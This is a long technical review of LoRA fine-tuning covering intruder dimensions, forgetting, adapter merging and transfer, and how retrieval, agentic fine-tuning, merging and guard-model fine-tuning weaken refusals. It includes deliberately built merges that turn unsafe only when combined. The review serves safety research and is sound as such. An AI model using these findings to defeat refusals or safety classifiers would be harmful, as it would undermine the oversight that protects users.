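Any matrix can be split into channels, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. Each channel takes the input's component along its input direction, multiplies it by the strength, and outputs the result along its output direction. The input directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions. The strengths are called singular values, and the directions are called singular vectors. The leading singular vectors, those with the largest singular values, are the directions in which the matrix has the most effect.

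Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared singular vectors before and after fine-tuning. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A singular vector *y* of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder dimension if its similarity to every singular vector *x*ᵢ of the original is below a threshold ε:

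$$\max_i \cos(y, x_i) < \varepsilon$$

They usually checked the ten leading vectors of each matrix, tried a range of values for ε, and ignored the sign of the cosine.

It may seem odd that a vector can be unlike all the singular vectors of the original, since together they cover the whole space. In many dimensions this is easy. Take a 100-by-100 matrix with distinct numbers between 0 and 1 on its diagonal, evenly spaced, and zeros elsewhere. Its singular vectors are the 100 coordinate axes and its singular values are the diagonal numbers. Now let *u* be the vector with 0.1 in every position. It has length 1 and a cosine of exactly 0.1 with each axis. Adding 5 times the projection onto *u* is a rank-1 update:

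$$W' = W + 5\,uu^{\top}$$

The leading singular value rises from about 1 to about 5.5, because the update contributes 5 and the original matrix contributes roughly 0.5, the average of its singular values. The new leading singular vector is almost exactly *u*. Its cosines with the original singular vectors are all between 0.09 and 0.11, so it is an intruder at any usual threshold. No entry of the matrix changes by more than 0.05, but the changes have a large combined effect because they all act in the same direction.

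An update of the same overall size does not always have this effect. Adding 0.5 to each diagonal entry also gives a sum of squared changes of 25, but it raises every singular value by 0.5 and leaves the singular vectors unchanged.

An intruder direction also has some effect in the base model. In the example, *u* is an equal mixture of all the old singular vectors, and the original matrix already turned an input along *u* into an output about 0.6 times as long. After the update, the output is 5.5 times as long as the input.

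### Intruders and forgetting

Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for intruders in RoBERTa, an older model with about 125 million parameters, and in 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models fine-tuned on mathematics, code or instructions. LoRA produced them in RoBERTa up to rank 16 and in LLaMA2-7B up to at least rank 256. Full fine-tuning produced almost none among the top ten singular vectors. The gap between the two methods was smaller for the model trained on code when the researchers examined all the singular vectors, perhaps because code differs so much from ordinary text. *VeFA* (2025) separately found LoRA intruders in a larger RoBERTa model on a range of language tasks.

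In one series of RoBERTa runs at different learning rates, the number of intruders had a correlation of 0.97 with forgetting, measured as loss on text like the pretraining data. For LLaMA2-7B, the correlation was 0.59. The number of intruders had no clear relationship with accuracy on the new task in either model.

A correlation like this could arise if longer or stronger training caused both the intruders and the forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore changed the intruders directly. They took the strongest intruder in each matrix, with singular value σ and output and input directions *u* and *v*, and multiplied its strength by λ:

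$$W_{\text{new}} = W' + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma\,uv^{\top}$$

Setting λ to 1 leaves the model unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder dimension. The table gives the relative change in task accuracy and the share of the added pretraining loss that disappeared.

| Model and task | LoRA rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting removed, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting removed, λ = 0.3 |
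|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 16 | −2.7% | 28.2% | −15.0% | 46.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 256 | +0.5% | 15.5% | −0.1% | 33.3% |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.0% | 33.2% | −1.6% | 50.6% |
| RoBERTa, textual entailment | 1 | −0.6% | 11.0% | −8.3% | 14.5% |

When the researchers instead shrank a neighbouring singular vector inherited from the base model, forgetting increased. This is good evidence that intruders cause some of the forgetting and are often stronger than the task requires. The abstract's claim that forgetting is "vastly localized" to intruders is harder to support, because most of the forgetting usually remained after an intruder was shrunk. However, the intervention left second and third intruders in place, so it may underestimate the total effect of intruders. The rank-16 result also shows that performance on the new task sometimes depends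 on the intruder.

Intruders are clearly not the only cause of forgetting. Full fine-tuning produces almost no intruders, yet it forgot more than LoRA in most of these comparisons. The exception was a test in which Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA into the weights before starting the next task. Intruders accumulated from task to task, and the low-rank LoRA models lost their earlier skills faster than the fully fine-tuned one. Intruders are more useful for explaining why one LoRA forgets more than another.

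How LoRA compares with other fine-tuning methods depends heavily on the learning rate. Higher rates gave RoBERTa similar final accuracy but more intruder dimensions, and at the highest rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) found that LoRA forgot least in 9 of 12 settings but most in one setting that used an unusually high rate. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) found that full fine-tuning at a low enough rate can beat LoRA on both learning and forgetting.

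When Shuttleworth and colleagues fixed α at 8 instead of setting it to 2*r*, even high-rank LoRAs had intruder dimensions and forgot more, even though γ was smaller. This seems to be because the update used fewer of its available directions. They estimated the update's effective rank, the number of directions that carry most of it. For a rank-768 LoRA, this was below 50 with α fixed at 8 and above 100 with α at 2*r*. For full fine-tuning, it was above 400.

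### The threshold law

In the 100-dimensional example, the intruder does not appear as soon as the update does. If its strength is 0.1 instead of 5, the leading singular vector still has a cosine of about 0.98 with the old one. The cosine falls below 0.5 when the strength reaches about 0.3. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, give a formula for where this happens in a real weight matrix. They multiply a finished LoRA update by a number *s*, so that the matrix is *W* + *s*γ*BA*, and predict that an intruder will appear at

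$$s^* = \frac{\bar\theta}{\gamma\,\sigma_1(BA)}$$

The denominator, σ₁(*BA*), is the largest singular value of *BA*, which is the strength of the update's strongest direction. The numerator, θ̄, is the strength a new direction needs to stand out from the original matrix. The adapter as trained has *s* = 1. If θ̄ is 3 and the strongest direction has strength 2, then *s*\* is 1.5 and the update is at two thirds of the threshold. If *s*\* is below 1, the formula predicts that the matrix already has an intruder.

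Only the singular values of the original matrix are needed to compute θ̄. For a square matrix with *p* singular values σᵢ, the formula reduces to

$$\frac{1}{\bar\theta} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{z_0}{z_0^2 - \sigma_i^2}$$

where *z*₀ is a point slightly above the largest singular value. Terms with σᵢ close to *z*₀ are large, so a matrix with many singular values bunched near the top has a low threshold. The threshold can never exceed *z*₀. The derivation assumes that the update's directions have no particular relation to the original singular vectors, as if someone had picked them at random.

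Xie and Alanwar describe the law as having no fitted parameters, but someone must still choose *z*₀. Setting it to exactly the largest singular value would give a threshold of zero for every matrix. When they varied its distance above that value from 0.01% to 3%, θ̄ typically changed by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in standard language models. θ̄ is therefore stable enough for a rough prediction, though this variation is no smaller than the margin of error in their main test.

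For that test they trained 18 LoRA adapters on seven base models, at ranks 16 and 256, and set the criteria for success in advance. They scaled the update to each adapted matrix by 25 values of *s*, covering a hundredfold range, and recorded the first value at which one of the ten leading singular vectors had a cosine below 0.5 with every singular vector of the original matrix. The predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one in 82% of the 9,840 layer scans. The formula did about as well, at 81%, on six adapters trained and published by others. Intruders tended to appear 1.2 to 1.5 times earlier than predicted, partly because trained directions are not really random.

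Two simpler predictions make the 82% less impressive. Giving every layer its adapter's median measured threshold scores 83%, because thresholds within an adapter are similar, although this requires running the scans first. A rough condition from Shuttleworth and colleagues, which uses the original matrix's largest singular value in place of θ̄, scores 71% but orders the layers slightly better than the new law, with a correlation of 0.72 against 0.66.

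Xie and Alanwar acknowledge that localisation is the weakest part of their case. The law did better at identifying which layers of a finished adapter had intruders. Given one layer with an intruder and one without, it ranked them correctly 89% of the time on average. A second version of the law, which averages two ways of defining the top of the spectrum, placed 98% of thresholds within a factor of two. They chose that average after seeing these results, but it then scored 99.7% on the six outside adapters, which they had not used in making that choice.

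### Update strength and damage

To connect intruders with behaviour, Xie and Alanwar measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as they scaled up the updates. The median threshold in the table is the value of *s* by which half of an adapter's matrices had an intruder.

| Adapter | Median threshold | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 1 | *s* = 2 | *s* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions, rank 16 | 3.80 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
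| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics, rank 256 | 1.74 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 13.7 | 15,562 |
| Mamba-2.8b, mathematics, rank 256 | 1.00 | – | 9.8 | 14.2 | 2,478 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics, rank 256 | 0.65 | – | 9.7 | 9,092 | – |

A perplexity in the thousands means the model can no longer predict ordinary English. A high learning rate or a large α can make an update too strong, even though nobody would deliberately deploy an adapter at four times its trained strength. Across 16 adapters, the point at which perplexity reached 1.5 times its base value correlated at 0.86 with the median threshold.

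Any large enough change will break a model, so Xie and Alanwar also compared changes of equal size. When they scaled up only the layers in Mistral that the law placed above their thresholds, perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340. When they scaled up only the other layers, with the same total change to the weights, it rose to 39. The same comparison in Qwen and Llama gave a difference of only about 1.5 times, so the very large difference comes only from Mistral, which is a fragile model.

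The models differed greatly even with the same training recipe. At rank 256 and normal strength, intruders appeared in none of OLMo-2's adapted matrices, 8% to 17% of those in Qwen and Llama, 45% in Mamba and 91% in Mistral. Settings mattered just as much, since raising Mistral's learning rate from 0.000025 to 0.0008 increased the share of its matrices with intruders from 0% to 100%.

Raising Mistral's rank from 8 to 256 increased the share from 49% to 91%, whereas Shuttleworth and colleagues found fewer intruders at high ranks. The learning rate may also explain this disagreement. Shuttleworth and colleagues lowered it as the rank rose in their RoBERTa experiments, while Xie and Alanwar kept it constant.

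### The update budget

Developers can use the law to limit the damage. Before training, they compute θ̄ for each layer and reduce that layer's α where necessary so that the strongest direction should finish at no more than 70% of the threshold. The rule never increases α. On the rank-256 Mistral adapter, it cut the rise in WikiText-2 perplexity from 4.71 to 1.77, and performance on the mathematics task improved slightly. The original adapter had also lowered Mistral's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, from 62.6% to 53.4%, and the capped versions recovered about half of that loss.

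Reducing α by the same amount in every layer gave similar results, so setting a separate budget for each layer added little. Halving the learning rate did better. It cut the rise in perplexity by 76%, to 1.12, with equally good mathematics scores.

The law is therefore mostly useful for showing which models need gentler training. Qwen was already well below its thresholds, so the rule had almost no effect on it, as expected. But θ̄ alone is not enough to predict how strong an update will become, so the rule also needs a calibration figure from an earlier training run. Xie and Alanwar have not tested whether a figure from one model family works for another. They also note that their own 18 adapters all used one recipe, with α set to 2*r*, that five of the seven base models had adapters for only one kind of task, and that most configurations had a single training run.

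Counting intruders can also miss part of the problem. *VeFA* found that a layer with a moderate number of intruders sometimes had a large share of its update in those intruders, and the reverse also occurred. None of these studies tested misbehaviour, so a LoRA that stays below every threshold could still change what a model refuses.

### Few parameters, large changes

Hu and colleagues measured a case in which fewer parameters produced a larger change. They calculated the size of one query matrix in GPT-3, and of two updates to it, as the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The original matrix had a size of 61.95, the rank-64 update 3.57 and the rank-4 update 6.91. The rank-4 update was almost twice as large as the rank-64 update, with a sixteenth as many trained parameters. In the directions where it acted, it was about 21 times as strong as the original matrix.

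The change can also grow while the number of parameters stays the same. Xie and Alanwar trained two rank-64 adapters on Qwen2.5-7B for the same mathematics task. One used the usual scaling, γ = α/*r* = 2, and 1% of its matrices had intruders. The other used a variant called rsLoRA, where γ = α/√*r* = 16, and 66% of its matrices had intruders.

By contrast, when Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned Qwen and Llama on the same data, the updates were spread over roughly 350 to 400 directions, and the strongest new direction typically reached less than 1% of the threshold. Training only a few parameters doesn't guarantee a small change, so a developer who wants to know how much a LoRA has changed a model has to measure the update itself.

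## Plugins, shared adapters and combined adapters

People who download a LoRA adapter often combine it with other adapters, or load it onto a base model slightly different from the one its author used. Tests of the adapter on its own are a poor predictor of how the resulting model will behave. Developers also connect models to search engines and other tools. This doesn't change the weights, but it can affect what a model refuses.

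### Three meanings of "plugin"

"Plugin" can mean an adapter that a program loads alongside the base model, an adapter that a developer has merged into its weights, or an external tool whose output goes into the prompt.

Loading an adapter doesn't change the base weights, so one copy of the model can work with many adapters. *Heirloom* (2026) describes a rank-16 adapter for Qwen3-1.7B that has 17.4 million parameters and takes up 35 MB, about 1% of the base model's size. A program can also choose adapters separately for each request. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) describes a method that picks 20 adapters for each input and weights them by relevance.

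Merging adds the adapter's changes to the model's weights. With a single LoRA, the merged model behaves as it did with the adapter attached separately, apart from rounding, but removing the adapter later requires a copy of it or of the original weights. *Compress then Merge* (2026) points out that merging several adapters also makes it harder to trace a behaviour to the adapter or provider responsible.

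A retrieval system searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches into the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Web browsers and calculators also add their results to the prompt. The added text works like a hard prompt, except that neither the developer nor the user chose the words.

| Plugin | Base weights | Text the model receives | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
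| Loaded adapter | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unload the adapter |
| Merged adapter | Changed | Unchanged | Subtract the update or restore the old weights |
| Tool or retrieval system | Unchanged | Includes the tool's output | Disconnect the tool |

### Why the effects of adapters do not add up

Two LoRA updates to the same matrix simply add, but the network's response to them does not. Take a unit in an MLP that fires only when its input exceeds 0, and suppose that on some prompt its input in the base model is −1. Two adapters each add 0.6:

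$$\max(0,\,-1+0.6)=0, \qquad \max(0,\,-1+0.6+0.6)=0.2$$

The unit doesn't fire with either adapter alone, but it does with both. The reverse can also happen. If a unit that helps to trigger refusals has an input of 1, and each adapter lowers that input by 0.6, the unit still fires with either adapter alone but not with both. Someone who tested the adapters separately would see the model refuse each time.

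Even without such thresholds, adapters interact because a network has many layers. Suppose one adapter adds *A*₁ and *A*₂ to two consecutive matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂, and another adds *B*₁ and *B*₂. The combined model computes

$$(W_2+A_2+B_2)(W_1+A_1+B_1)\,x$$

The expanded product includes the terms *A*₂*B*₁*x* and *B*₂*A*₁*x*, neither of which appears when only one adapter is used. In each, one adapter's change to the second layer acts on the other adapter's change to the first.

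One proposed remedy is to make the updates orthogonal (at right angles). *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) found that merged LoRAs did much worse on vision tasks when their directions were less orthogonal. But orthogonality can't rule out interactions. Suppose the unit in the example has two inputs, both equal to 1. One adapter adds 0.6 to the weight on the first input, and the other adds 0.6 to the weight on the second. These updates are orthogonal, but together they still switch the unit on. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) forced the outputs of merged LoRAs to be strictly orthogonal and found that their effects still did not separate cleanly.

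This also weakens one of the arguments in *LoRA on the Go* for the claim that its adapters rarely interfere. The paper reports that only about 16% of the selected pairs pointed in partly opposite directions, but adapters can interfere without opposing each other. The method's stable benchmark scores are better evidence for the claim.

### What merging does to skills

In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) merged four public adapters (for mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine) into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested the merged model on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (programming problems). TIES, in the last row, is a merging method that drops small changes and resolves conflicts where adapters change the same weight in opposite directions.

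| Model | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| No adapters | 70.7% | 62.8% |
| All four at full strength | 60.3% | 44.5% |
| All four at half strength | 70.5% | 56.1% |
| TIES | 71.2% | 54.3% |

The adapters' separate effects are enough to explain the GSM8K loss without any interference between them. Alone, the code, mathematics, general and medical adapters changed the score by about −2.2, −4.7, −5.3 and +1.6 points. That adds up to −10.6, and the merged model lost 10.4. In a similar test on Mistral-7B, a mathematics adapter raised the score by 2.9 points and a general one lowered it by 13.3, but the two together lowered it by only 5.1, about half what their separate effects would predict. On HumanEval, the merged model lost 18.3 points, while the code adapter alone lowered the score by 3.0. Without HumanEval scores for each of the other three adapters alone, it is unclear how much of the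 remaining loss came from interactions.

Halving the updates restored the GSM8K score but also brought the model closer to its base. None of the four adapters clearly improved GSM8K on its own, so weakening them did little harm on that test. The mathematics adapter, whose update was about ten times as large as any of the others, lowered the score. When Aharon and colleagues searched for the best strength for each adapter, they got −0.5 for the mathematics adapter, which means subtracting half of its update. The resulting model scored 67.2% on the full test, better than the plain sum but worse than the half-strength version.

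Merging may also bring back behaviour that an adapter had suppressed. Zou (2026), in *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, trained one adapter on medical text and another on medical instructions, both for Qwen3-14B. As the medical-text adapter's share of the merge increased, the model started writing out its reasoning even when told not to. However, the headline 3- to 15-fold increase was measured with the instruction adapter at zero weight, so it compares one adapter with the other and does not measure the effect of using both together. Zou also notes that the training data may have contained written-out reasoning.

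### What merging does to refusals

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two full fine-tunes of the small model Gemma-3-1B-IT. One had learned to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, and refused 88% of them. The other had learned to grade how harmful medical prompts were on a four-point scale, with 77% accuracy. Four merging methods all produced models that still refused 81% to 85% of the harmful requests but graded at most 13% of the medical prompts correctly. Random guessing would get about 25% right, so the merged models probably often failed to give a grade.

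The two updates were almost orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they did not oppose each other. But the refusal update was four to five times as large as the grading update in every layer. It was trained on about 262,000 examples, compared with 9,000 for grading. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples, three of the four merging methods still gave at most 10.5% grading accuracy. The fourth reached 20%, but its refusal rate fell to 29%. Size seems to matter, but equalising the data did not make the two skills compatible. Scaling the two updates to the same size before merging would test the effect of size more directly.

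This merge preserved refusals because the larger update had taught them. A larger update that weakened refusals might dominate in the same way. But merging ordinary fine-tunes doesn't always damage safety. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tested ten pairwise merges of five task-specific models with plain harmful requests and found almost no harmful compliance, though plain requests are the easiest kind for a model to refuse. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that someone can deliberately build models that pass safety checks individually but become unsafe when merged.

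### Moving an adapter to another base model

An adapter only fits matrices of the right shape. *Heirloom* describes a phone model whose next generation has fewer layers, a different kind of attention in three quarters of them, and a new vocabulary, so the old adapter cannot be attached. This is inconvenient but obvious. If two versions have the same architecture, an adapter trained on one will load on the other without an error, which makes any mismatch harder to notice.

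Such mismatches are easy to make. Aharon and colleagues searched Hugging Face for adapters for two popular models and randomly sampled 80 of the results. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 (66%) named a different base model in their configuration files. This figure measures how often the search returned an adapter for the wrong base, and many of these adapters may work perfectly well on the base they name.

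One adapter listed for Llama 3.1 turned out to be for Llama 3. Adding it to the four-adapter merge lowered GSM8K accuracy by another 23 points. Aharon and colleagues attribute this drop to the wrong base model, but the adapter's update was also nearly three times as large as the largest of the other four, which could have caused much of the drop.

Other evidence suggests that the change from Llama 3.0 to 3.1 is not enough to explain such a loss. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) took the full weight change from instruction-tuning Llama 3.0 and added it to the pretrained-only Llama 3.1. GSM8K accuracy rose from 56.6% to 79.8%, not far below the 86.5% of the official instruction-tuned Llama 3.1. On an instruction-following test, the modified model did slightly better than the official one.

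Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned several checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 on the same mathematics data and swapped the resulting weight updates between them. The final checkpoint scored 65.5% without fine-tuning and 75.5% with its own update. An update from a checkpoint 6,000 steps earlier raised the score to 77.1%, but one from much earlier in pretraining lowered it to 17.3%. They conclude that updates transfer best between models that are linearly connected, meaning that averages of their weights also work well. Whether an update transfers therefore depends less on the version number than on how the weights changed between versions.

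These were full fine-tunes, but Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, found a milder version of the problem with LoRA. They trained Llama-3.1-8B further on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news in turn, and reattached an old adapter after each stage. The adapter always worked less well than on its original base, but the model still did better with it than without it. The best strength for the adapter can also change. In a related test on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, the model scored 52.4% with the old adapter and the base model's update both at full strength. It scored 73.4% with the adapter multiplied by 1.8 and the update by 0.3, though some of that gain may come from undoing most of the update.

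These results all concern skills, so a developer who moves an adapter would still have to test refusals on the new base.

### Retrieval and refusals

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without retrieval. In the main retrieval condition, the model received five Wikipedia paragraphs and an instruction to answer only from them. Eight models became clearly less safe. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's barely changed. Gemma-7B appeared safe with retrieval, but it also refused 22% of harmless questions, so it may just have been bad at using documents.

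Harmful documents were not the main cause. Automated judges found no harmful answer in 94.7% of the retrieved sets, yet Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time with those sets. Sometimes a model turned harmless information into harmful advice, for example by using a paragraph about police GPS trackers to explain how to escape pursuit. In other cases it added dangerous details that were not in the documents, although it had been instructed to use only the documents.

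In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) controlled the documents more carefully. They gave five models 346 harmful questions with no documents, with a document containing the answer, with documents on the same topic but without the answer, or with random harmless documents. Every model gave harmful answers most often when the documents contained the answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered 6.4% of the questions correctly with no documents and 41.3% with the answer available. On-topic documents without the answer made Qwen-2.5-7B clearly more harmful and Phi-4 slightly more so, but the other three models stayed near or below their usual rates.

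The two studies differ on how much harmless documents matter. This may be partly because An and colleagues counted a document as unsafe only if two automated judges agreed, so some of their "safe" documents may have contained useful parts of an answer. They also changed the instruction along with the documents. The studies used different models too, and the Qwen result shows that the effect depends on the model.

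Random documents gave the lowest rate of harmful answers in all five models, so a longer prompt alone is not enough to weaken refusals. But the models often declined because the random documents lacked the information, and a model that refuses for that reason may answer when the search engine finds more relevant documents.

### Fine-tuning for agent tasks

Giving a model a web browser changes only its input, but developers often also fine-tune the model to use the browser well. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on harmless demonstrations of web navigation and code generation. The table shows percentages before and after fine-tuning.

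| Model and domain | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2 → 22 | 24 → 62 | 32 → 8 |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5 → 17 | 27 → 54 | 3 → 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3 → 7 | 14 → 57 | 3 → 13 |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41 → 70 | 30 → 42 | 40 → 37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 51 → 84 | 50 → 78 | 20 → 3 |

All five models completed more harmful tasks, but not always because they refused less. Qwen refused more often than before and still completed four times as many harmful tasks. A model that can barely operate a website will fail at harmful tasks as well as harmless ones, so some of the increase probably reflects greater skill. Llama and Gemini also lost most of their refusals, which is a change in propensity. Both changes make the agent riskier to deploy, but only the drop in refusals is a loss of safety training.

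### Guard models

Some systems also use a guard model, a separate model that checks requests or replies for harmful content. Fine-tuning the guard model can make the system less safe even if the main model stays the same. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, a paper for a 2026 AAAI symposium, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for three guard models on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. Granite Guardian's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 85% to 0%, WildGuard's fell from 35% to 5%, and Llama Guard's rose from 5% to 15%.

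These figures come from only 20 prompts, so each prompt accounts for five percentage points. The researchers also detected refusals by keyword, which is an odd way to test models designed to classify text. Llama Guard normally answers "safe" or "unsafe", which may be why it seemed to refuse almost nothing even before fine-tuning.

After fine-tuning, all of Granite Guardian's outputs were ambiguous. It neither clearly refused the harmful requests nor helped with them, and its internal activations no longer distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. It had apparently stopped working, which is still dangerous if the rest of the system treats anything other than a clear refusal as permission to continue.

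The evidence for WildGuard is stronger, because Hossain and colleagues also tested it on four standard sets of harmful requests, with Llama Guard judging the replies. WildGuard's harmful compliance rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. This rate covers only WildGuard's own replies to harmful requests. A company that fine-tunes a guard model would also need to know how many harmful requests it still catches when it screens users' requests, and how many harmless ones it now blocks.

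## Whether language and reasoning abilities survive fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model inherits a capability if it can still do what its base model could do. Test scores often fall after fine-tuning, and a lower score can have several causes. Fine-tuning may have erased the ability, or the ability may remain in the weights while the model does something else instead. Fine-tuning may also have changed only the form of the answers, so that correct ones no longer match the format the test requires. The fix depends on the cause, as it did for the bilingual model that stopped replying in French.

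### Telling erased abilities from hidden ones

Suppose a model could solve school mathematics problems but scores close to zero on them after fine-tuning on customer chats. If it now writes "that comes to forty-two pounds" where the scoring program looks for "42", only the format has changed. If it gives a wrong answer straight away but solves the problem when told to work step by step, it still has the ability but doesn't use it by default.

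| Test | Erased | Present but unused | Hidden by format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the content and ignore the form | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Change the prompt | Fails | Often passes | Often passes |
| Look for the answer in the activations | Absent | Often present | Present |
| Retrain briefly, then test on new questions | Slow recovery | Fast recovery | Fast recovery |

The third test usually relies on a probe, a small classifier trained to read some quantity from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may be unable to use it, and a powerful probe may compute the answer itself. Retraining has a similar problem, because it can teach an ability from scratch. Researchers can deal with this by comparing the model with one that never had the ability, or by testing arbitrary facts left out of the retraining data, such as strangers' birthdays,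 which the model can't infer from other people's birthdays.

### The wrapper account

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argue in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities. The model usually learns a small transformation on top of those abilities, which they call a wrapper. They worked with models simple enough that they knew what each had learned. They either compiled a program directly into a transformer's weights or trained a small transformer on strings from an artificial grammar.

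Jain and colleagues' main task was counting letters. In the most lopsided version, 99.9% of the counting examples in pretraining were for counting the *a*s in a string and 0.1% were for counting the *b*s. They then fine-tuned the model to count *b*s, using strings that always had exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could get every training example right by counting the *a*s and then applying a wrapper that adds one.

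After this training the model did badly at counting *a*s, but deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of that ability and damaged the new one. Probes could also still recover the number of *a*s from the activations. These results held best when the learning rate was a hundredth of the pretraining rate. At a tenth of the pretraining rate, the probes did worse on models that had relied on the shortcut.

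Some hidden abilities came back much faster than others. Models that had often practised counting *b*s in pretraining, and so had less need of the shortcut, relearned to count *a*s in 100 to 1,000 steps. A model with a wrapper took about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had learned only to count *b*s took 4,500 and needed the higher learning rate. The model with a wrapper was therefore faster than the comparison model, but not by a lot, and the results of deleting neurons are better evidence that its ability had survived.

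Jain and colleagues also tested models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists and then retrained them to write twists again. The most thorough removal method left twists in 12% of stories, the same share as for a model pretrained without them. After 30 steps of retraining, the two models pretrained with twists used them in 44% and 56% of stories, compared with 31% for the model pretrained without them. After 300 steps the figures were 81%, 69% and 44%. By 3,000 steps the difference had mostly disappeared. Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, so they may come from very few stories.

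The account depends partly on a generous definition of capability. Jain and colleagues count a capability as present if a simple linear readout of some layer gives the right answer, even if the model never outputs it. They also built the shortcut into the counting data, and most real datasets probably don't contain such a convenient one. Their suggestion that safety training is a wrapper is a separate claim that needs evidence about refusals.

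### Forgetting that a little training reverses

Later experiments showed the same pattern with facts. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and then taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

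To check whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. It got nearly 100% right when they did this after the first 150 steps, and 96% at the end of training on the new people. The retraining set was large, but it could not have supplied the answers to the test questions. They conclude that the early steps had disrupted "task alignment", meaning how the model applies its knowledge to the questions. The disruption was harder to prevent than to reverse. Freezing the lowest layers during the new training raised accuracy on old tasks from 11% to 44%, and no other method they tried for preventing forgetting got above 22%.

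A model can partly recover old facts without retraining on old material. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) pretrained a transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B. The answers about each group, such as home towns, came from a separate list. They then fine-tuned the model on new people, with all the answers taken from B's list. Recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered while it was learning them, and then slowly declined. When the new answers came from both lists, recall of A and B declined slowly without first collapsing.

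Some invented scores show how a fact can be hidden in this way. Suppose that for a question about someone in A, the right town scores 5, the other towns on A's list score 2, and the towns on B's list score 0. Early in fine-tuning, the model learns to answer from B's list, and because it processes all such questions similarly, its scores for questions about A change too. If every town on B's list gains 6 points, the model answers wrongly, but the right town is still 3 points ahead of the other towns on A's list. Subtracting the shared change makes the right town score highest again.

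The recovery depends on normalisation, in which the transformer rescales each internal vector to a fixed length. A large shared shift therefore shrinks the part of the vector that distinguishes one person from another. This doesn't matter while the model is still wrong about the new people. Once it has learned them individually, the shift makes them harder to tell apart, so training reduces it. The smaller changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating and cause the slow, lasting loss. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared change in the scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

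They found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model, when they tracked facts it already knew. Recall recovered after training on invented people with random attributes, but not after training on real products and their manufacturers. Their explanation is that a product's type helps predict its maker, so the shared shift stays useful and training never removes it. Removing the strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. The edit also removed some of the new facts. It resembles the experiments in which shrinking an intruder dimension reduced forgetting, but it acts on the update rather than the finished matrix.

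These results may also help explain a well-known finding. Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2024 that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly during fine-tuning and, as they learn them, give more false answers to questions about facts they knew before. A shift towards the new answers would produce such errors. But it can't be the whole explanation, because in the experiments with random attributes, recall improved again as the model learned the new facts.

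### What LoRA keeps

Researchers comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning test the model with its adapter attached. For *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman, Portes and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics, using both raw text and pairs of instructions and answers. They measured learning with HumanEval and GSM8K, and forgetting with the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. Higher scores are better throughout the table.

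| Training data | New skill, full | New skill, LoRA | General score, full | General score, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Code, instructions | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 |
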